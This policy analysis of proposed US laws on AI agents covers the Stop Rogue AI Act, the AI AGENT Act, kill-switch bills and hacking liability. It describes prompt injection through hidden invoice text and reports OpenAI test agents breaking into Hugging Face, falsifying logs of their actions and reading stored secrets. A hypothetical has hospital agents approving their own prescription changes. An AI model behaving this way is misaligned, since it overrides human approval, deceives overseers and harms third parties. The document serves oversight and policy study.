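The standards would cover real-time monitoring for data theft, agents that exceed their approved limits, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For example, a criminal could send the repair company an invoice with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent might treat the line as an instruction and pay the criminal. The agent's signature would be valid and the sum could be under $10,000, so neither the identity check nor the spending limit would stop the payment.

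A simple rule could require the payment system to compare the account number on an invoice with the supplier's record and hold any payment that does not match until a person has telephoned the supplier. This is probably more reliable than using a second AI model to spot suspicious text, because no wording in an invoice can change the rule. But such rules work only for dangers that somebody has anticipated.

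The bill also calls for logs. Sabin describes them as "tamper-proof", though "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since the usual technique reveals a change without preventing it. The technique uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string that changes completely if the data changes at all. The software computes a string for each log entry from that entry and the previous string:

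hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes the 40th payment from $9,000 to $900, the 40th string no longer matches its entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute that string and every later one, so the company must regularly copy the latest string to a system the agent cannot reach. The recomputed log will then no longer match the copy.

Such a log would have been useful at OpenAI, where some agents falsified records of their actions. However, a chain of hashes cannot reveal an action that was never logged. The payment system should therefore record each payment instead of relying on the agent to report it.

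### Cutting off access

Under the bill's standards, an organisation would be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time. An agent often uses an access token, a temporary digital pass that other systems accept. Revoking access can mean refusing to issue a new token, cancelling the current one, or both.

The difference could be expensive for the repair company. Suppose its tokens last 15 minutes and the payment system checks only whether a token has expired. If the agent makes a payment every ten seconds, it could make up to 90 more after the company stops issuing tokens. A system that checks a central list before each payment would stop the agent almost at once, but would also stop all payments if the list became unavailable. Either way, the company might not recover money that had already left its account.

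Cancelling the agent's token is also not enough if it has found other ways in, such as the stored secrets that OpenAI's agents could read. If the invoice agent had read a password in the mailbox, the company would have to change that password. It would also have to stop any other agents that the invoice agent had started. A useful standard would therefore require organisations to practise shutting an agent down fully, as well as to have a shutdown button.

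### How a voluntary standard becomes a contract term

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The two accounts differ slightly on how binding they would be for contractors. Gottheimer's office writes that the bill "requires" contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Sabin reports that it "would push for" contractors bidding for new deals to meet the standards.

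If it is a requirement, the standards would probably take effect in stages. After NIST published them, procurement officials would write a contract clause citing them. The Air Force would put the clause in its next invitation to bid, and the repair company would have to accept it to win the work. Failing to keep an inventory would then breach the contract. A company that knowingly claimed to comply when it did not could also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss.

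The Defense Department has used this method before. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The publication is not binding by itself, but defence contracts require companies to follow it and pass the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the information. Commercial customers may then ask for the same controls, so a procurement rule can influence companies that never sell to the government.

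It is unclear how much of a contractor's network the agent standards would cover. A rule limited to federal work might not cover the invoice agent when it pays for parts for a commercial airline, although the company would probably find it simpler to use the same controls for all the agent's work. The scope matters more for OpenAI, which is also a defence contractor, because a rule for its entire network could cover the agents in its internal tests, while a rule for contract work alone probably would not.

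Applying the rules through new contracts would also be slow, because NIST would have a year to write the standards and procurement rules can easily take another. A company with a long contract might not be subject to the clause until renewal. Small subcontractors would need help, because few have staff who could run continuous discovery or manage signing keys.

### The June amendment to the defence bill

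Gottheimer had already proposed the same idea in June, in an amendment he and Lawler co-sponsored to the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. According to the summary in House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), the Secretary of Defense would have worked with the director of NIST and the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information to write standards for the "secure development, deployment, and operation" of agents.

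The September bill puts NIST in charge instead, which seems sensible for standards meant for ordinary businesses as well as the military. CISA would work to ensure that federal civilian agencies apply the standards and would join NIST in adding them to existing cybersecurity guidance. The sponsors' description of the bill deals mainly with organisations that have agents on their networks and gives less detail on how developers should build agents. Vendors would still face some pressure to sign their software, since a contractor could hardly verify an agent's origin without a signature.

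The Rules Committee recorded the amendment as submitted in June, number 731 on a list of more than 1,300. Submission did not guarantee a vote, and in July the committee limited floor debate to a shorter list of amendments. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows that the House then combined many of these into large packages and adopted a package by voice vote. It is not clear whether the House considered the agent amendment. Even an amendment that the House adopts can be dropped when the two chambers agree on a final defence bill.

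The sponsors introduced a separate bill, which suggests that they were not counting on the defence bill, although the July break-in gave them a good reason to try again anyway. The separate bill could still become part of a larger one, and standards for federal purchases would fit naturally into a defence bill.

### Agents in federal agencies and NIST's current work

In November, lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the agents that federal agencies use. According to DiMolfetta, this accompanied the proposal for a cyber and AI review board and a plan for closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. The Stop Rogue AI Act would already cover agencies' purchases and use of agents, so Congress would need to reconcile the two. Otherwise, an agency might have to keep two inventories of the same agents, each with its own definition of what to include.

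NIST has begun work on agent security without waiting for Congress. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents, and announced an initiative on agent standards in February. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The Stop Rogue AI Act would therefore add less to the technical work than its sponsors' announcement might suggest. It would mainly add a deadline, the link to federal contracts and CISA's role in getting agencies to use the results.

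### The AI AGENT Act

S. 5051 covers consumers' use of agents on third-party platforms. Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, and the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) record lists him as the only sponsor. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner presented it alongside the Secure AI Development Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, that act would require secure testing of advanced models before release and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

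The main purpose of S. 5051 is to promote competition. Its official title refers to promoting competition and reducing the cost of switching between online services, and does not mention security. DLA Piper connects it to a similar bill that Warner first introduced in 2019. A platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let each user appoint an outside agent to deal with it "on the same terms as a user". The bill includes security rules largely because it would force platforms to give access to outside agents that they might prefer to keep out.

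### Registration and certification

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (June 2026) sets out the registration system in detail, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced bill has the same main parts. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could use a platform's interface for agents. The same rule would apply to people who run an agent only for themselves, such as a programmer whose home-made agent manages her social media account through the interface.

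The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the rules ("self-attestation"). The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not expressly make providers wait for the result, so a dishonest provider might have access to people's accounts for six months before anyone checked its claims. Senator Warner's office says registration should keep out malicious apps such as Cambridge Analytica's "This Is Your Digital Life", a personality quiz that harvested Facebook users' data. A similar app could do much of its damage in six months, so it would be safer to require an evaluation of agents that handle money or private messages before they get access.

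Independent certification bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and check periodically whether providers meet them. The FTC would presume that a certified provider had followed the rules unless there was evidence to the contrary (a "rebuttable presumption"). No single provider or platform could own or control a certification body or supply most of its revenue. But a body could still get all its revenue from the companies it certified, for example if three large providers each supplied a third.

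### Duties of loyalty and a link to a person

The draft borrows from the law on trustees and financial advisers, who must put a client's interests before their own. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" and protect the user's data. It could not sell that data or use it for advertising. The provider could not escape these duties through its terms of service, even if the user accepted them.

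Some commissions would still be allowed. Warner's office mentions affiliate links, which pay the provider when a user buys something, as a possible source of income so long as the agent does not put the provider's interests first. An agent would probably break this rule if it booked a $400 flight that earned its provider a commission and passed over an equally good one at $350. Such violations may be hard to detect, because the draft would require real-time records of the agent's actions but not of the options it rejected, so the cheaper flight might not appear.

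The duties formally fall on the agent, but providers would have to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply. The draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider where there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so a fine for a single disastrous error might depend on showing that the provider's precautions were inadequate. A separate clause would let the FTC remove a provider from the register if one of its agents violated the duties, apparently even once. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule is a little over $50,000, so a fault that harmed 10,000 users could in theory cost the provider more than $500 million.

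The bill would also tie each agent to the person it acts for, which CyberScoop describes as a way to "establish human ownership" of agents. The FTC would write rules so that platforms could verify that a request came on behalf of a real user and users could easily withdraw permission. NIST would identify or write technical standards for the permission. For example, the permission could be a digitally signed statement that a particular agent may spend up to $200 a week on groceries for a particular customer until the end of March. The shop could check the limit and the customer's signature without the agent holding the customer's password.

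An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would then owe the user the same duties. This rule is useful because a chain of agents could otherwise leave nobody clearly responsible. The user could direct the agent to delete its records, which would protect privacy but also let someone who had used the agent for fraud remove some of the evidence, though the platform would still have its own records.

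Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* says that the privacy and security safeguards the scheme depends on "are not yet in place". The draft's timetable makes this worse, because platforms would have to give agent providers documentation of their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, while NIST and the FTC would have 180 days for the technical standards and verification rules. Platforms might design their interfaces before the standards are ready and then have to rebuild them.

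### When could a platform block an agent?

A platform may have good reasons to block an agent, but it may also want to protect its own shopping assistant from a rival, and can easily present this as a security concern. The draft tries to separate these motives by listing acceptable reasons for blocking an agent and letting the FTC review some of the platform's decisions.

| Reason | What the platform could do | What the agent's provider could do |
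|---|---|---|
| The provider has not registered | Block the agent | Register |
| The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity | Block the agent | Complain to the FTC |
| The customer has withdrawn consent | Block the agent | Obtain the customer's consent again |
| The agent fails the platform's published privacy or security standards | Block the agent, explain why to the provider and report to the FTC | Fix the problem, with 14 days to do so, or appeal to the FTC |
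| The agent makes too many requests | Charge a fee or limit use, in proportion to cost, complexity and risk | Ask the FTC to review the fee or limit |

The draft puts the 14-day period in brackets, which suggests that Warner had not settled on it. The platform could keep the agent out until the provider showed that it had fixed the problem. On appeal, the FTC could restore access if the denial was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. This standard favours the platform. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a small company with a single product could run out of money while it waited.

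Security staff may instead worry that a platform would have to tolerate an agent's first fraud, as the word "repeatedly" suggests. The platform could probably avoid this by relying on its security standards, which it may set where reasonably necessary to address a threat. Those standards and the reports on denials would be public, with sensitive business information removed from the reports. That should make it easier to notice if a platform cites security problems only in its competitors' agents.

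Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a platform that opens an interface to outside agents also gives attackers a new target. A criminal who took over one popular agent might reach the accounts of everyone who uses it. Prompt injection is a particular danger because a shopping agent has to read pages written by sellers. Some sellers will try to make their products attractive to agents, while others may try to get an agent to reveal the user's personal information. The FTC would have to distinguish advertising from manipulation. The bill also would not settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract, which would matter if the agent made an unauthorised purchase.

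### Outside attackers

Hugging Face could have kept a perfect inventory of its own agents and still suffered the July attack, because the intruding agents belonged to OpenAI. Criminals will not register their agents with the FTC or attach an honest signature. A network can refuse agents that fail to identify themselves, but only if it recognises them as agents, and one that uses a stolen employee password may look like the employee.

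The controls would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where the monitors were off and staff did not act on the signs they saw. The inventory would have added little, because OpenAI already knew who had built and launched the agents. A standard for real-time monitoring would address the lack of monitoring. Staff inaction is harder to fix with a technical standard, although NIST could recommend that organisations automatically suspend an agent when it takes over a system it has no permission to control.

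Logs help mainly after the damage is done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than 13 hours, so a security team that reviewed its logs once a day might have been too late to stop them. The company's log showed what the agents had done, but not who was responsible for them. Logs are still worth having, because without them investigators depend on whatever the agent's operator chooses to hand over.

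### Backers with products to sell

Three of the five supporters that Gottheimer's office lists for the Stop Rogue AI Act have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, including tools for monitoring AI agents. GoDaddy sells domain names and the certificates that identify websites. Infoblox sells services for managing and securing the domain name system, and praised the bill for promoting discovery standards built on that system. If NIST included the domain name system in its standards and federal contracts required those standards, Infoblox and GoDaddy could gain customers.

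The companies may still be right. They know the technology well, and both GoDaddy and Infoblox asked for open standards that work with any vendor's products. But an open standard can still favour companies that already sell the equipment. NIST could limit that advantage by specifying results instead of methods. For example, it could have a tester place an unregistered agent on a contractor's network and require the contractor to find it within an hour, by any method. The test would also show whether the product the contractor had bought worked.

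## Could the government order a model to be shut down?

The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations cut off their own agents. Two other House bills would let the government stop the model behind the agents, if necessary for every customer. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security do this once a model has gone out of control, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce do it when a model threatens a catastrophe. An order could take effect within a day on a model that runs on its developer's servers. It would have little effect on copies that other people have downloaded, and would often come too late to stop a fast attack.

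### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government has already forced two models offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls now applied to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic's account is that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

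The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. Both models were offline by the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls later in June.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of authority. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, and the department had often done so for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The secrecy led some people to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply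 chain risk in February.

The sponsors of H.R. 9917 cite this episode as one reason for their bill. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, they complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" and claim that the bill addresses both this problem and the Hugging Face break-in. That claim is doubtful. In June, researchers had found a way to misuse a model, but no model was known to have gone out of control, so Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act under the bill. The bill's exclusion for structured testing might also have prevented an order over the break-in.

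### The procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July begins with what companies must be able to do. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would write a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce output
- end users' access
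- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

Ending users' access would not have affected OpenAI's July tests, because only OpenAI was using the agents. Stopping inference would have halted them. The draft does not explain what "shut down" means beyond stopping inference, but it cannot mean deleting the model, because the company would have to preserve the weights. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, but these are due three months after the binding rule.

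In an emergency, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of its activity), notifies operators and users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
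4. DHS verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review.
5. The Secretary sends Congress a report on the incident and the order. The draft sets no deadline for it.

DHS could not act on a warning alone, because an order requires an incident that "has occurred". The incident need not have hurt anyone, since a loss of control is enough. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft mentions a credible risk only in the part about what companies must be able to do.

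The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The draft does not require the company to petition the Secretary first, so it could go to court on the first day.

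The draft sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift it once the company has fixed the fault. A company that missed the 60-day deadline might have no clear way to put its model back into service, though an expiry date would be a simple fix.

A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, could cost up to $2 million a day. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for coverage, could owe a full year's revenue after 25 days of defying an order. One with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for some time, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

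The penalties have a large loophole, because the 30-day grace period for technical defects applies to emergency orders as well as to late reports. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency could apparently avoid any penalty by repairing the switch within 30 days.

### The Commerce Secretary's power in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House bill text of 22 July would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a revised summary in November, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

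The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one very harmful incident. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. A court might well require more, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45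 days at most.

A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The Secretary would have to lift either kind of order once the risk had passed. Commerce would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. H.R. 9917 has no publication requirement, so an order under it could be as secret as the one to Anthropic.

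| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Companies | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Any frontier developer |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days (provisional), then 90 days (final, renewable) |
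| Review by the department | Petition within 48 hours; answer within 5 days | Request for a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 days |
| Review in court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, also a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison |

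The prison term could matter more than the fines, because an executive at a very rich company would risk it personally. But a developer that Commerce had wrongly shut down could wait up to 45 days before a court would hear any claim except a constitutional one.

The two bills could also conflict. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Commerce power as the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to this power, and H.R. 9917 does not. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, DHS might be able to stop a model after a minor loss of control but not when the model threatened a catastrophe. Adding an express reference to the Commerce power to H.R. 9917 would solve the problem.

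### Example: a model that hospitals use

Suppose 300 hospitals use prescribing software that runs on a frontier model hosted by the model's developer. The software's agent reads patients' records and drafts prescription changes, and its instructions require a doctor to approve each one. After a model update, the agents at 12 hospitals start marking their own changes as approved. Pharmacists notice after several patients have received the wrong dose.

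DHS could probably treat this as a loss of control under H.R. 9917, because the agents bypassed a safety restriction in a hospital. The developer might object that the agents were still pursuing the intended goal of keeping prescriptions up to date. The draft lists several measures short of a shutdown for DHS to consider when it writes the rule on companies' capabilities. A proportionate order could use any of them.

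| Measure | Effect on the hospitals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disable changes to prescriptions | The agent still summarises records, and doctors enter the changes | The developer may not control this function |
| Slow the model down | Pharmacists have time to check each change | Some errors may still get through, and patients wait longer |
| Suspend the 12 hospitals | The other 288 carry on | The same fault may appear there next |
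| Return to the version before the update | Most work continues | The developer must have kept the old version ready, and it may have faults of its own |
| Shut the model down | All 300 hospitals lose the agent | So does every other customer, from banks to schools |

The first measure is the best, but the developer may not be able to take it. The developer runs the model, but the company that sells the prescribing software usually decides what the agent can change in a hospital's records. If that company earns too little for H.R. 9917 to cover it, DHS could give orders only to the developer. The developer may see all 300 hospitals as a single customer account, so even a narrow order could cut them all off. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it could not separate foreign users from Americans.

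A shutdown would also harm patients. If the agent drafts 400 changes a day at each hospital, and a staff member needs five minutes to draft each one by hand, a shutdown would add about 33 hours of work a day at each hospital, or 10,000 hours across 300 hospitals. Some patients would get their medicine late, including at the 288 hospitals where nothing had gone wrong. The draft requires DHS to consult Commerce and the intelligence director before an order, but not the Department of Health and Human Services, which knows far more about hospitals. DHS could consult it anyway, but Congress would do better to require consultation with the department responsible for the affected sector.

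Commerce would have more trouble acting on the first Monday, because the FRONTIER Act requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Several wrong doses would not meet that threshold. But the same update is running in 300 hospitals, so Commerce could argue that many more patients are in danger. The developer would reply that mistakes in different hospitals are separate incidents.

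If Commerce won that argument, the FRONTIER Act would allow a more precise order, because Commerce could restrict a single use and make the restriction depend on whether a particular safeguard is in place. It could ban the model from changing prescriptions unless a system outside the agent's control confirmed the doctor's approval. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10, Commerce would have to decide by day 40. To keep the restriction in force, it would need to issue a final order by day 45, and that order could last until day 135 without renewal. If the approval step worked again in the second week, the developer could ask Commerce to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

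### Orders are slower than agents

No order could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI linked its agents to it only a week after it ended. The 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log averaged more than 230 an hour over three days. At that rate, even if DHS had known on the first day, an order that took a day to prepare would have arrived after more than 5,000 further events.

A company can use its own off switch much sooner than a government order could arrive, so a duty to build one is more useful than the power to issue orders. But the switch only helps if the company notices the problem in time, and OpenAI did not. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill. Good containment would help in the first hour of an attack,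 which is too early for a government order to help.

Shutting down a model does not undo what its agents have already done. Malicious software like the kind Claude published in one of Anthropic's tests can keep running after the model stops, and a stolen password can still be used. The program that runs the agent might also switch to another company's model. A company ordered to shut down a model would therefore need to trace what its agents had changed, and the duty to preserve telemetry should help with that.

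### Downloaded copies and models abroad

A developer can stop a hosted model because every request goes through its servers. If a hospital has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer can't shut it down. The developer could stop offering the file, but other sites might still have copies. Rep. Ted Lieu's bill is much better suited to closed-weight models, and he referred to "advanced closed-weight models" when he argued for urgency in August (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

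Unless it provided otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and helped them evade it. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer could therefore face penalties. But a hospital that had downloaded the model earlier and ran it independently would probably not be acting with the developer, so the order would not bind it.

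The government's ability to shut down a model depends more on who controls it than on where it runs. An American developer can usually switch off a model that it runs in a European data centre, and the June order cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide. A foreign company could also be a covered entity under H.R. 9917, which has no nationality test. DHS could investigate the company abroad where the law allowed, but could struggle to collect a fine or inspect a server there without the other government's help. The draft gives DHS no separate power to make an internet provider block a foreign model.

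### Services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised a concern about continuity soon after H.R. 9917 appeared, because a business may not know which model its software uses until that model stops. The bill would require the developer to notify users only as soon as practicable after an order, so users might learn of a shutdown from an error message.

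Backups can reduce the damage from a shutdown. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June, Anthropic's customers could still use other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. A programmer can switch models quite easily, but a hospital would first have to check that the replacement handled doses correctly. H.R. 9917 lists switching to a backup as something for DHS to consider, but does not require companies or their customers to prepare one. Hospitals and other critical services would be safer if they tested both a second model and a way of working without AI models before an emergency.

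### Supporters and critics

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before the session ends and has called it "a common sense idea". His office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed way to shut down their models. The poll is good evidence that voters support an off switch, but it does not show that they want DHS to control it. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues that companies with reliable controls will release products faster and win more customers. His argument also mainly supports having the switch, which a careful hospital might demand from its supplier without any law.

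OpenAI did not immediately comment on the bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic's response to the June order suggests what a company might object to. The company called the problem with its safeguards narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The FRONTIER Act would partly address that complaint by giving the developer the evidence at a hearing and requiring written findings for a final order. H.R. 9917 would not expressly require DHS to share its evidence with the company.

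Critics of the FRONTIER Act worry that it would let the government monitor smaller incidents but not stop them. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of a model that escapes its sandbox. The developer might have to report the escape, but Commerce could not suspend the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees it as an advantage that Commerce would intervene only when a catastrophe threatened. A high threshold makes sense for shutting down a model that millions of people use, but less sense for pausing an internal test, which would inconvenience few people outside the company.

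## Who would be liable when an agent breaks into a computer?

When an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may want compensation and prosecutors may want to charge somebody. Both would struggle to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in under the main federal hacking law, because that law applies only if a person meant to get in. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Murphy, would remove much of that obstacle. The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects, but it might not help a corporate victim like Hugging Face.

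### The hacking offences

The CFAA dates from 1986 and protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Five of its offences could apply to a break-in by an agent.

| Provision of 18 U.S.C. 1030 | What prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and obtained information | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
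| (a)(4) | The defendant did so knowingly, to further a fraud, and obtained something of value | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | The defendant knowingly sent code or a command and intentionally caused damage | 10 years in more serious cases |
| (a)(5)(B) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | 5 years in more serious cases |
| (a)(5)(C) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | 1 year |

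Most of the facts of the Hugging Face case fit a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The agents used stolen credentials, ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded private code, all without Hugging Face's authorisation. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or told an agent to break in. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

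Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment, complete with a confession, if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That change would alter the legal result because a company is criminally responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, and their intent counts as the company's. No court has extended that rule to software.

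Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim that it did not know what its agents might do. Criminal law sometimes treats people as intending a result that they know is practically certain, and a large test can make a rare event very likely. If a company launches 20,000 agents, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outside system, the probability of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

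Still, courts rarely treat that kind of statistical knowledge as intent. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but prosecutors don't charge it with murder. Kajunju's argument also applies only to break-ins that happen after a company has learned of earlier ones. In the July case, the prosecution's best evidence would be that OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after its staff found, on 5 July, that somebody had taken over an internal service. This shows that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, but not that anyone there meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

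### Was it reckless to run the tests?

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a possible case under (a)(5)(B) against a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model a route to outside networks. They argue that such a company may have recklessly disregarded a known risk.

OpenAI's conduct gives that argument plenty of support. It had removed the filters against high-risk hacking, its agents had already reached the internet in May, and it was not running its monitors on the tests. OpenAI could answer that it had built a sandbox and was measuring a danger the public would want measured, but a jury might well find the company reckless anyway.

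But (a)(5)(B) requires recklessness only about the damage. The access itself must still be intentional and unauthorised, so proof that OpenAI ran a reckless test would not close the main gap in the case. Cohen and colleagues quote the clause in full but don't address this difficulty when they conclude that it creates a plausible theory of liability. Prosecutors would also need to show "damage", which the statute defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying private code may not be enough, although running commands on a company's servers could be.

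Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets a victim bring a civil suit for compensation, usually if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the break-in. However, the victim must show that the defendant violated the statute, which again requires intent. The section also rules out suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so Hugging Face could not simply argue that OpenAI had built its agents carelessly.

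### The Morris worm and the Porsche update

Since the early days of the CFAA, courts have dealt with programs that broke into computers without further direction. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that guessed passwords and exploited software flaws to spread between machines. He intended it to spread quietly, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. It held that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

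*Morris* would help a prosecutor show that a person can access a computer through a program that runs by itself, and that unexpected damage is no defence. It would help much less in proving intent, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says Morris "accidentally created an internet virus", which makes the two cases look more alike than they are, since the accident was how fast the program spread. *Morris* would fit someone who told an agent to get into as many computers as it could, even if the agent did more harm than they expected.

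In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that a software update Porsche sent remotely to customers' cars had damaged his. A federal trial court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent, although Porsche had not meant to do any harm. The ruling did not establish that Porsche had broken the law, because courts assume at that early stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Porsche had also chosen to send the update to those particular cars, much as a company might send an agent into a client's network with permission for one task and find that it has done another, whereas nobody at OpenAI made a comparable choice about Hugging Face.

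Anthropic's most serious incident is closer to *Bowen* in one respect, because people instructed Claude to attack a named target. But they believed the target was made up and did not know that a real website used the same name. Because they were unaware of the facts that made the access unauthorised, prosecutors would probably fail to meet the Justice Department's own test.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

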